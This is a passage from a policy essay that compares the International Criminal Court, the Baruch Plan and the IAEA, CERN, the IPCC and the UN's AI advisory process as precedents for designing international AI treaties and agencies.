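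The postponement also drew complaints from the Arab states, which called aggression "the mother of all crimes" and objected that the statute contained only a reference to it. When part of a treaty is postponed, the governments that care most about it have to trust the others to return to it. The institution also has to be able to work without that part for a while, as the court could because it had three other crimes. An AI inspection agency could not start work without a definition of the models it was meant to inspect.

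### Sixty ratifications

The statute required sixty ratifications, the higher of the figures delegates had suggested in 1995. It did not specify which states had to ratify, so the court could open without any of the major powers.

Before the statute took effect, a preparatory commission wrote the court's rules of procedure and detailed elements of each crime to guide the judges. The United States had proposed the elements. The commission completed both texts by general agreement by its deadline of 30 June 2000. It wrote one rule, on handing over suspects, to accommodate American concerns. The statute entered into force in July 2002, four years after the vote in Rome and thirteen years after Trinidad and Tobago's request.

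### The cost of going ahead without the major powers

The United States, China and Russia are not members. Russia had supported the package in Rome, which shows that a state may vote for a treaty and still not join it. China had objected to jurisdiction without state consent and to a prosecutor who could start cases alone.

The United States objected to the court trying people from countries that had not joined. If an American soldier allegedly commits a war crime in a member state, the court can act because of where the crime took place, even if the US government objects. The amendment proposed on the last day would have required a non-member's consent before the court could try its officials or agents. Any government could then have protected its officials by not joining. That would have brought back much of the weakness the British had identified in 1952, when they argued that states would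 not surrender their own leaders.

So the conference could not have met the American demand without giving up much of what most delegates wanted the court to do. Even then, the United States might not have joined. It won concessions on the elements of crimes and on handing over suspects, but still did not ratify.

The court can do some of its work without the major powers. It can try a militia leader whom a member government arrests and sends to The Hague, but it is much less likely to try a leader whose own state refuses to hand him over. Its warrant for Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, for example, has been outstanding since March 2023.

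The court has also faced active opposition since 2025. In February of that year the United States responded to the court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, by freezing the assets of several court officials and banning them from entering the country, according to Africanews' *'Threat to US sovereignty'* (2026). In June 2026 three sanctioned judges sued President Trump and other American officials. In July the State Department announced a campaign to stop the court from operating, and said it would press other countries to leave the court and stop funding it.

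By September the United States had sanctioned about a dozen staff of the International Criminal Court, and Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad had all announced within a year that they would leave, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. The court had 125 members.

American pressure explains some of these departures better than others. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in 2025, before the campaign began, and accused the court of neocolonial repression. Venezuela gave formal notice in July 2026. *US welcomes Venezuela's move to leave international court, urges others to follow* (Kurt, 2026) reported that its foreign minister complained of bias against African and Latin American countries, but the court had also been investigating alleged crimes in Venezuela since 2021.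 Chad is the clearest case of American influence. Its foreign minister said that an American official had called on 23 July to ask the country to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later.

Even Chad gave other reasons for withdrawing, including that nine of the court's thirteen investigations concerned African countries, according to *Five countries announce departure from International Criminal Court* (Walker, 2026). The court had recently removed its chief prosecutor, so it faced the campaign without settled leadership. Withdrawal normally takes effect a year after formal notice, so Venezuela and Chad remain members until July 2027.

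Five departures out of 125 are a small loss so far. The sanctions may prove more serious because they punish individual judges and staff for doing their work and could make others reluctant to take the jobs. Iva Vukušić, a researcher at Utrecht University, said the campaign would test whether members were willing to defend the court "if it costs them something real".

A court that needed the consent of the accused's state would have given the United States much less reason to attack it. But it could not have pursued Putin or Netanyahu without the consent of the governments they led. The members kept a court that could at least accuse powerful people, and as a result it now faces sanctions and has lost members. If the campaign against the court cuts off its funding or staff, that choice will look much worse than it did in 2002.

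### The court as a model for an AI moratorium

The court has also come up in the debate about AI treaties. Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, discussed it in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He considered how states might enforce a treaty that stopped the development of dangerous AI, for example by limiting the computing power developers could use. He argued that comparisons with nuclear inspection were incomplete because private companies do most AI development, so an AI treaty would have to bind companies and researchers as well as governments. He thought treaty designers should study the court because it is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on individuals.

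He suggested borrowing the statute's principle of complementarity, so that an international body would step in only where a national regulator failed. He also suggested borrowing its detailed duties of cooperation, since a developer's staff, offices and data centres may be in different countries. He wanted designers to learn from the court's political history too, including disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

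Pearce acknowledged that the comparison has limits. The court tries people, not companies, and he thought states were unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He also assumed for the sake of argument that states had already agreed to a treaty. Getting states to agree was the court's biggest problem, and the argument is much weaker without that assumption.

If a moratorium used the court's rule on jurisdiction and the United States did not join, the moratorium's enforcement body would have no jurisdiction over an American company that trained a banned model in Texas, because the company would not be from a member state and the data centre would not be in one. The body could act if the company trained the model in a member state, but the company could avoid this by training at home. War crimes are different because armies often commit them in other countries, which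 may be member states. A moratorium would therefore depend far more than the court does on whether the countries where developers work join.

Timing is another difficulty. The court mostly deals with crimes that have already happened, and its trials can be useful years later, whereas a moratorium is meant to stop a model from being built. If an international body first had to establish that a national regulator was unwilling to act, as under complementarity, it could run out of time to intervene. Designers could give the body a short deadline or immediate powers of inspection, but they would have to find a working example somewhere other than the court.

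The court's enforcement record is not encouraging either. According to Walker's report, the court had seven defendants in custody in July 2026. Cooperation duties bind only the states that accept them, and the American sanctions of 2025 and 2026 show how a powerful non-member can punish an institution's staff. An AI body that relied on a few hundred inspectors would be open to the same pressure, because they would have bank accounts and families to protect. Pearce's advice to study the court's political history has become more relevant since he gave it, although the lesson is mainly about which states have to join.

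Pearce's strongest practical idea, which drew less on the court, was to use international oversight and penalties to stop a company from developing a model unlawfully in one country and profiting from it in another. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some AI systems and sets fines of 35 million euros. Countries with a large combined market could refuse to let a company sell such a model, whether or not the company's home government had joined the treaty. This could make unlawful development less profitable, but it would not stop a company or government that wanted the model for its own use.

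## The Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The United States twice proposed an international body for atomic energy. The first, in 1946, would have controlled the world's uranium and every plant able to make material for bombs. The Soviet Union had helped start the talks before the Americans had a plan, but the talks failed. In 1953 the United States proposed a much more limited agency. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal at first, then joined after the Americans began drafting without it. The agency was founded in 1957 and still exists. On the face of it, these two cases count against the view that states should show interest before anyone drafts a treaty.

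### The authority proposed in 1946

In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to sponsor a resolution creating a UN commission on atomic energy, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials prepared for the president. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

The American government then had to work out what to propose. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department turned to a group of outside consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, led the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. The group wrote a plan in about two months, and the government published it in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

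The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb, so inspectors in a national plant would have had to guess what the government meant to do next. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do the dangerous work itself. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it would have owned all mining, refining and production of the raw materials, run its own reactors and carried out its own research, including on weapons. Countries could have kept power stations and laboratories if the Authority licensed and inspected them. It would have supplied them with "denatured" material that supposedly could not be used in a bomb, but making such material later proved technically impossible.

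Under the plan, the authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government would end up with all of them if the system broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer had directed, says the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position. Senators trusted Baruch, who promised them in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and sign nothing without the consent of Congress. But he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. By the time he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he had revised the report's proposals to give private companies a role in mining and refining, punish violators swiftly and remove the Security Council veto over that punishment.

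### Who would take the first risk

The American plan had several stages, starting with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy its existing ones only after the authority was in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start, while the United States gave up little and could have walked away partway through. In December 1945, the State Department had presented a looser version in Moscow, under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

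Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. The United States would thus have disarmed before anyone had agreed how to inspect Soviet territory.

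The most visible dispute was over the veto. Baruch wanted to stop a country caught making bombs from vetoing its own punishment. Gromyko replied that weakening the rule of unanimity among the permanent members would harm the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. If they are right, the veto mattered much less than the order of the steps, even though the two governments argued over it for months.

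### Why the talks failed

A technical committee of the UN commission found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by 10 votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet abstention was enough to defeat the plan because Soviet mines could not be put under an international authority without Soviet consent. The commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments in 1947 and admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

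Wu criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, American officials were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet government wanted both propaganda and information about the American bomb programme.

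Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation is more convincing than Wu's. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb throughout the talks, and better diplomacy is unlikely to have persuaded it to stop while the United States still had a monopoly. However, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet side. Soviet sponsorship of the commission in 1945 was a commitment only to discuss control, so it was a poor guide to whether the Soviet Union would let foreigners own its mines.

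### A smaller proposal and a Soviet refusal

President Eisenhower made the second proposal to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, would give some of it to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Eisenhower hoped this would begin to shrink the stocks available for bombs. He also said the agency could start without the suspicion that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

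The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential account from 1956, says the speech reflected a real wish to spread the benefits of atomic energy. It also says the speech helped counter a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union agreed in January 1954 to talk, on condition that every second meeting dealt with such a ban. In March the Americans gave the Soviets an outline of the agency. In their reply of 27 April, the Soviets mostly ignored the outline and insisted that states first renounce the use of nuclear weapons. They argued that small contributions would not reduce the material going into bombs, and that nuclear power stations would produce more of it. The Americans answered that the agency was not meant to be a disarmament measure, which largely conceded the first point. The second concern was justified, and preventing the misuse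 of civilian reactors later became the agency's main job.

That summer the United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. It consulted Britain and Canada, then brought in France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. The group included every substantial uranium producer outside the communist countries, but no country from Asia or Latin America. State Department officials considered adding India and Brazil but thought eight governments were already a lot for drafting.

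The Americans, British and Canadians wrote most of the early drafts. Morehead Patterson, the chief American negotiator, wanted a broad text that left details such as the location of the headquarters to the agency. The drafters argued most about the composition of its Board of Governors. They considered giving permanent seats to the countries with the most advanced programmes, but all eight governments wanted one. Under their draft of August 1955, the agency could begin once eight countries had ratified, including any three of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Canada and France. The Western countries could therefore have started it alone.

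### From eight governments to eighty-two

The eight sent their draft to all eighty-four members of the UN and its specialised agencies on 22 August 1955. They had planned to collect comments, revise the text and then invite countries to join. In the General Assembly that autumn, many governments objected that they had too little say. Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the division between "haves" and "have-nots" that the industrial revolution had produced. The eight then agreed to hold a conference for all prospective members.

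They also invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the drafting group. According to the State Department's history, the Americans sent the invitations partly to pre-empt a similar meeting that the Soviet Union had proposed. The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956, with written comments from thirty-nine governments to consider. All twelve voted for the revised text, although four, including India and the Soviet Union, reserved their positions on parts of it.

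Eighty-two states attended the conference in New York in September and October 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, describe the result in *Atoms for Peace*. Countries with neither uranium nor nuclear expertise proposed most of the amendments, and about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. An amendment from Indonesia and Pakistan passed by 76 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. It let the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, discuss any matter within the statute and make recommendations. A Polish proposal to let the General Conference set the agency's general policy failed by 37 votes to 24, and the Board kept final authority over most matters.

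By then the main division was between uranium producers and the future recipients of aid, rather than between Washington and Moscow. The historian Roehrlich found in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* that producers and recipients often faced each other as rival blocs, while the American and Soviet governments at times understood each other strikingly well. Many developing countries feared "atomic colonialism". India led the resistance to safeguards, the checks that would stop recipients from using the agency's help for weapons. The Soviet Union supported India, although it had asked for inspectors a year earlier.

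The conference adopted the statute unanimously, and seventy states signed it on 26 October. An annex to the statute created a preparatory commission the same day, made up of the twelve drafting states and six others. The annex is reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The statute entered into force nine months later, in July 1957, whereas the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court took four years.

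Ratification was less smooth in the United States. According to *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Bechhoefer, 1959), a small group campaigned to stop the Senate from approving the statute. The government never published its delegation's report on the conference. Bechhoefer suspected that this was because the report credited many countries with shaping the text. Those countries' changes had won the statute support abroad, but opponents could have used the report to argue against ratification.

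Bechhoefer and Stein recommended the same method for future treaties, with a small but representative group writing the text and a conference of all members changing it only if two-thirds demand it. They had helped run the process, so their approval isn't surprising. The word "representative" reflects a lesson from the negotiation, in which the first group of eight was unrepresentative and had to add countries before others would accept its work.

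### What each side gave up and gained

| | Authority in the Baruch Plan, 1946 | Agency in the statute of 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States would destroy them | No effect |
| Plants able to make bomb material | Under international ownership or control | Stay with governments and companies |
| Nuclear material | Under the authority's control | Voluntary contributions from members |
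| Inspection | All nuclear activity, in every member state | Projects the agency helps, and others that governments ask it to check |
| Punishment | No veto in the Security Council | The agency reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

Even Eisenhower's more modest hope of shrinking weapons stocks had largely faded. Bechhoefer and Stein expected the agency to do little, if anything, to reduce the arsenals of the three countries that then had nuclear weapons.

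The United States got an agency built largely on its own design, kept its bombs, and remained free to make nuclear deals directly with other countries. The Soviet Union also kept its bombs and gained a say in how nuclear technology spread. As it had asked, the agency reported to the General Assembly and, where appropriate, the Security Council. It did not get its way on membership for communist China or on a three-quarters majority for financial decisions. Countries without a nuclear industry were promised materials and training, and gained a vote on the budget. In return, those that took the agency's help accepted inspections, which did not cover the existing nuclear arsenals.

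### Did the draft bring the Soviet Union in?

The dates in the State Department's history help to separate the effect of the text from the effect of other events.

| Date | Soviet position | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | No agency until states renounce nuclear weapons | Moscow had an American outline |
| November 1954 | Talks on the agency no longer have to wait for that | The Western group had a revised outline |
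| December 1954 | Votes for a resolution hoping for an agency "without delay" | No full draft yet |
| 18 July 1955 | Offers to join the talks and contribute 50 kilograms of material | The eight had a draft, but Moscow had not received it |
| 1 October 1955 | Accepts the draft as a basis, with amendments | Moscow had received the draft on 29 July |

The American outline did not persuade the Soviet Union in April 1954. The eight-state draft cannot have prompted the Soviet offer to join either, because the offer came eleven days before the draft arrived.

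The American decision to proceed without Soviet agreement better explains why the Soviet Union changed its position. The United States told Moscow in July 1954 that it felt free to go ahead, and announced this publicly in September. Two months later the Soviet Union dropped its main condition. It did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy around the world, and it saw the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts. If it had stayed out, a Western agency would have offered reactors and training to countries whose friendship it wanted.

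This pressure worked because the agency could be useful without the Soviet Union. Once the Americans had given up on reducing weapons stocks, Western countries could supply uranium and train engineers by themselves. Bechhoefer and Stein recalled that for about a year they faced the prospect of an agency confined largely to Western Europe and Latin America. That would have been disappointing but workable. The Americans could not credibly have threatened to start the 1946 authority alone, because it would have been pointless without the Soviet Union.

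Other causes also helped bring the Soviet Union into the talks. Relations had improved by July 1955, when the Soviet premier announced at a summit in Geneva that his country would contribute material. The Soviet Union had also begun its own nuclear aid to other countries, and under the proposal it no longer had to accept any limit on its weapons. The record does not show how much each of these mattered, and any of them might have been enough without a Western draft.

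The draft probably influenced what kind of agency the Soviet Union would accept. In July 1955 the Soviet Union wanted a clearing house in which suppliers would deal directly with recipients, and recipients would be responsible for keeping the material safe. By October it wanted the agency to hold the material and send inspectors. Between those dates, it had received the draft, and its experts had spent several days in Geneva discussing safeguards with Western scientists. The State Department thought the Geneva talks might have helped change the Soviet position.

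The first outline came before the Soviet Union showed interest in an agency, but the full draft came after it had dropped its main condition and voted for the resolution. The case gives some support for starting without a reluctant state when the institution can work without that state, but much less for the idea that drafting a text creates interest where there was none.

### How safeguards grew

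The statute allowed the agency to send inspectors, but few places were open to them. A country did not have to let them in if it built a reactor by itself or bought one directly from another government. Most countries got nuclear help through direct deals, as Bechhoefer and Stein had predicted. In the 1960s the United States began handing the agency the inspections required by U.S. deals. This gave the inspectors more work and experience, but a country's duty to accept inspection still depended on each deal.

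The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was signed in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, changed this. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from. The treaty placed no such duty on the five countries that had already tested a bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Even under the treaty, inspectors mainly checked what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the agency drew up a further agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it.

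People who favour modest beginnings can point to this history, since a weak agency became a much stronger one. Having an inspectorate already in place probably made the 1968 treaty easier to agree. But the agency needed that second treaty to take on its new role, and states negotiated it after the United States and the Soviet Union had both come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves. India, which had resisted safeguards in 1956, stayed out of the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

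The delay also allowed arsenals to grow, from fewer than 20 atomic bombs worldwide in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. A later treaty could slow the spread of weapons to new countries, but it could not restore the situation of 1946, when only one country had them.

### The comparison with AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested an "IAEA for AI", but scholars disagree about how much can be learned from the nuclear case. Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study it because people recognised nuclear technology as powerful and dangerous, its effects were still uncertain, and countries were racing to develop it. They found that in such conditions a government may officially adopt a plan that would normally seem extreme, but that its support can be brief or cynical, as it was in 1946.

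Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that thirteen of the thirty-five seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while members elect the rest with regional balance in mind. They suggest that an AI body would also have to recognise the leading powers without shutting out other countries. They also see the IAEA's help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology as a way to attract members.

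In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the comparison against critics such as Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Ian Stewart. The general objections, as they describe them, are that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology, that the paths to an AI disaster are less clear, and that American efforts did more than cooperation to contain nuclear technology. Backovsky and Bryson accept much of the history but think the critics underrate the IAEA, which inspects private as well as public sites and whose head contradicted the United States in 2003 over Iraq's alleged weapons. They add that AI is more tangible than it seems, because it runs on chips in buildings that need power and protection. Inspectors would therefore have something to inspect, but finding a data centre would not show them what the model inside can do.

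Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. One is the leading role of private companies, which Pearce also noted. Others are that AI is already in wide commercial use and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. They also argue that nuclear weapons reach a point of diminishing returns, because more bombs add little once a country can strike back after any attack. They see no such point for AI, which would make it harder for rivals to agree on where to stop.

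Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses that governments shared a clear view of the nuclear threat after Hiroshima but have no comparable agreement about AI. This difference is real but may matter less than he suggests. The 1946 talks failed even though the memory of Hiroshima was freshest then. The 1956 conference succeeded with a statute that promised electricity and training and did not restrict existing weapons.

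Nuclear energy and AI also differ in who owns the resources an agency could promise to share. In the 1950s the American government could offer the agency uranium because US law did not allow private ownership of bomb-grade and other fissionable material. Most governments today do not own the frontier models or chips that a similar AI agency might share, so they would have to buy access or compel companies to provide it.

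Wasil is also concerned about enforcement, because the agency can inspect a country and report violations but cannot punish them. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran agreed to limits in 2015, the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance. The inspectors did their job throughout, but the deal depended on decisions by the American and Iranian governments.

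Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the story to superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single international monopoly. The nuclear record supports this as a judgement about what states will accept, but partial measures left out the countries with the most weapons. An AI agency that left out the leading developers would miss the most capable models.

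The 1954 tactic of starting without a major power would suit some AI institutions better than others. A group of governments could set up a body for safety research or shared access to computing power without the United States or China, and either might later prefer joining to being left out. A limit on training frontier models is more like the authority proposed in 1946, because it would need both countries from the start.

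## Bodies that began work without a treaty: CERN, the climate panel and the UN panel on AI

*An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) traces Europe's particle physics laboratory to private discussions among physicists who advised the UN's atomic energy commission during the failed Baruch Plan negotiations. The physicists met daily and learned to work with diplomats. Some of them began to ask whether European governments could jointly buy research equipment that none of them would pay for alone. Kowarski was a physicist who took part in these discussions and later directed one of CERN's first planning groups.

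CERN had staff, a site and a design for its main machine before its founding convention took effect in 1954. The UN's climate panel, created in 1988, and its panel on AI, created in 2025, have no founding treaty. The three cases show how much an institution can do without a treaty in force, and what it still lacks.

### How CERN got its first money

By 1947 a new particle accelerator in California was producing discoveries that European physicists lacked the equipment to match. European politicians were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible. Nuclear physics suited both groups because the public was willing to spend money on atomic energy, but atomic research also involved secrecy. The physicists therefore chose to study particles at very high energies, a field that could attract funds through its connection to atomic energy but was far enough from uranium fission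 to avoid military secrets.

In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American physicist, raised the idea of regional laboratories at a conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The conference authorised UNESCO's director-general to encourage such laboratories and survey their likely costs and locations. Its resolution did not mention nuclear physics or Europe, and UNESCO had no budget for the detailed study a large laboratory would need. Italy made the first pledge that December. France and Belgium followed, and the three promised about $10,000 in total.

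Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, then used a method that Kowarski called deliberately unorthodox. He chose physicists in a personal capacity and had them report to him, whereas governments planning a joint scientific body usually appointed official experts from the start. The physicists came from eight countries and first met in May 1951. They proposed an accelerator at least as good as any in the world, along with a smaller conventional one that Europe could build quickly. They also suggested starting with a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months planning the laboratory, on a budget of $200,000 to $250,000.

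The scientists had been discussing aims and methods for months when UNESCO invited its European members to a conference in December 1951. Yugoslavia took part, but Eastern European countries did not respond to the invitation. At a second meeting, in Geneva on 15 February 1952, nine governments signed an agreement to set up a provisional council. Belgium and Norway had signed by early May.

The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States* (1952) lists the governments' pledges after the text. West Germany promised $35,000, Italy $25,000 and Yugoslavia $10,000. Norway limited its pledge to $5,000. Denmark offered the use of its Institute of Theoretical Physics instead of cash.

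CERN began without its founding treaty, but this agreement was itself a small treaty. It took effect once five states had joined and pledges had reached $100,000, which took eleven weeks. Kowarski attributed the speed to the small sums involved. States that had signed but not yet ratified it could take part fully.

The financial condition showed whether states were interested before the council spent anything. The 1951 criminal court statute had no comparable test. CERN's agreement also required the council to send governments a draft convention for a permanent laboratory, so governments gave their negotiating mandate and their first money in the same document.

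### What the provisional stage settled

The council first met in May 1952. It appointed Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist, as secretary-general and created four study groups. The senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven countries. Within fourteen months they and the council had settled most of what a founding convention needed.

| Question | Early 1952 | July 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Undecided | Geneva |
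| Main accelerator | An ambition to build the biggest in the world | A proton synchrotron of more than 10 billion electron-volts, a measure of particle energy |
| Second accelerator | A smaller machine of a known type | A synchro-cyclotron of about 600 million electron-volts |
| Cost | No full estimate | 130 million Swiss francs over seven years |
| Cost shares | Pledges of whatever each state chose to give | A fixed percentage for each state, later based on national income |
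| Britain | Observer | Signatory, due to pay nearly a quarter |

Some experts wanted to build the laboratory around an existing national centre, especially Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The planners sent the same questionnaire to local authorities in Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and Longjumeau, near Paris. The council chose Geneva in October 1952 but kept the theoretical work in Copenhagen for the first few years, which gave Copenhagen's supporters part of what they wanted. Some local politicians in Geneva opposed the laboratory and its supporters had to campaign for it, but more than 70 per cent of voters then approved CERN's arrival in a referendum.

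The accelerator's design changed most. In 1952 researchers at Brookhaven laboratory in the United States invented a way of arranging magnets that held a particle beam much more tightly. The CERN group realised that this could take its machine to 20 or 30 billion electron-volts, when the council had asked for at least 10. A convention written at the start of 1952 could have committed governments to an outdated machine. The one they signed in 1953 set only a minimum energy, so the engineers could use the new method. Any definition in an AI treaty that refers to the best models of the day could become outdated in the same way.

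According to the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Treaty Series, 1960), France and Britain would each pay 23.84 per cent of the budget, West Germany 17.70 per cent and Greece less than 1 per cent. From 1957 the shares would follow national income, and no country would have to pay more than a quarter of the basic programme's cost.

The convention would come into force once seven states had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland, the host, and accounted for at least 75 per cent of contributions. Switzerland was therefore the only country that could delay it alone. But if France or Britain had stayed out, every other country on the list except Greece would have had to ratify.

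This gave Britain a strong position, although it had not joined the provisional council. It attended as an observer and gave money as a "gift". After Amaldi visited London in December 1952, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, head of the British government's research department, took a leading part in the council's discussions of the convention and the cost shares. Britain signed in July 1953 and ratified that December.

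Auger's consultants had predicted that a small provisional body would gradually lead governments into larger commitments, and Britain fits this prediction well. However, Kowarski described Britain as undecided but "already interested and benevolent" in 1951, so its case is little evidence of whether planning can win over a hostile government.

### Digging before ratification

The twelve states signed the convention on 1 July 1953, but it took fifteen months to enter into force. In the meantime, the council moved engineers to Geneva, hired an architect and began excavating the site in May 1954. Kowarski acknowledged that this work would have been wasted if too few parliaments had ratified, but said the people in charge did not see it as a gamble.

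Little money was at risk. CERN spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs between May 1952 and September 1954, less than 3 per cent of the estimate for the first seven years. It had 120 staff when the convention took effect on 29 September 1954. For the next eight days, until the permanent council met, Amaldi was solely responsible for everything CERN owned.

Kowarski gave three reasons for CERN's unusual start. The planners had a sharply defined and exciting goal, scientists helped design the organisation itself, and the early work was cheap enough to run alongside the legal process. He was an insider describing a success, but the treaty texts and dates support at least the third reason.

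CERN also asked little of its members, a factor Kowarski did not list. Its convention excluded military work, let a state withhold information for security reasons and allowed members to leave after seven years. The laboratory did not need the United States or the Soviet Union to join. Its history is good evidence about institutions that offer governments something they want to share, but much weaker evidence about institutions that would restrict what governments or companies may do.

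### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needed no treaty because two UN agencies created it. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the governing bodies of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme established the panel in 1988 and asked for reports on the science of climate change, its effects and possible responses. The General Assembly endorsed the panel on 6 December that year. The IPCC says the Assembly, in its resolution, also asked it to consider elements for a possible climate convention.

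The panel published its first assessment in 1990. That same year, the Assembly noted the findings and decided to start negotiating a framework convention, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023). States adopted that convention in 1992, four years after the panel began.

Governments had a convention in mind before the climate panel had assessed anything, so the panel's report cannot have created all of their interest, though the story is sometimes told as if governments were simply responding to a problem scientists had discovered. They did wait for the report before giving a negotiating mandate. It probably helped most by giving the negotiators a common description of the problem, so that they could argue about who should do what.

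For the climate panel's reports, scientists write long chapters, which other experts and governments review, and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus, while the lead authors check that any new wording is consistent with the chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole and do not rewrite them in the meeting.

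The procedure is slow, and a government with something to lose can press for vaguer wording. But a government that has approved every sentence of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the findings later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

Approving the climate panel's science does not commit a government to anything. The United States took part in approving the panel's summaries but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The scientists could report how much warming to expect, but they could not settle how countries should divide the cost of preventing it.

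### The advisory body that did not recommend an agency

In 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its terms of reference included the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, its final report, published in 2024, did not recommend creating such an agency at that time.

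They gave two reasons. The case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The second reason was the members' judgement of what states would support, based on consultations in many countries. It would have weighed against a powerful agency even if they had been convinced one was needed.

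The members instead looked for steps the UN could realistically take within a year. They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN, along with help for countries that lacked computing power, data and trained people. To provide that help, they wanted a network of regional centres, which they called a "distributed-CERN". They thought CERN's pooling of money and talent was a better model for sharing AI than the early plan for an international stock of nuclear fuel, which had not succeeded. But they thought AI needed a less centralised approach than experimental physics.

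The UN panel on AI expected its advice on an agency to change if the risks grew. Possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". A future agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations.

The members partly recognised a tension in their advice. They wrote that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, yet under their thresholds governments would wait for signs of one. They suggested a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor developments and the proposed panel could commission research on when to act. Governments would still decide whether to begin a formal process. The report did not name anyone who would have to declare that AI had crossed a threshold, so governments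 could disagree about it indefinitely.

### From the Global Digital Compact to a panel

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Governments agreed in the compact to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, then took another eleven months to agree on the terms. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* mentions several months of negotiation in New York. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks.

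The UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025 said only that the compact dealt with the non-military domain. By 17 July the text stated that the activities of both the panel and the dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain", and the final resolution kept this wording. The limit may have made agreement easier, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI because armed forces and civilians can use the same general-purpose model. The advisory body had pointed out that such AI, unlike ships and aircraft, does not divide easily into civilian and military uses.

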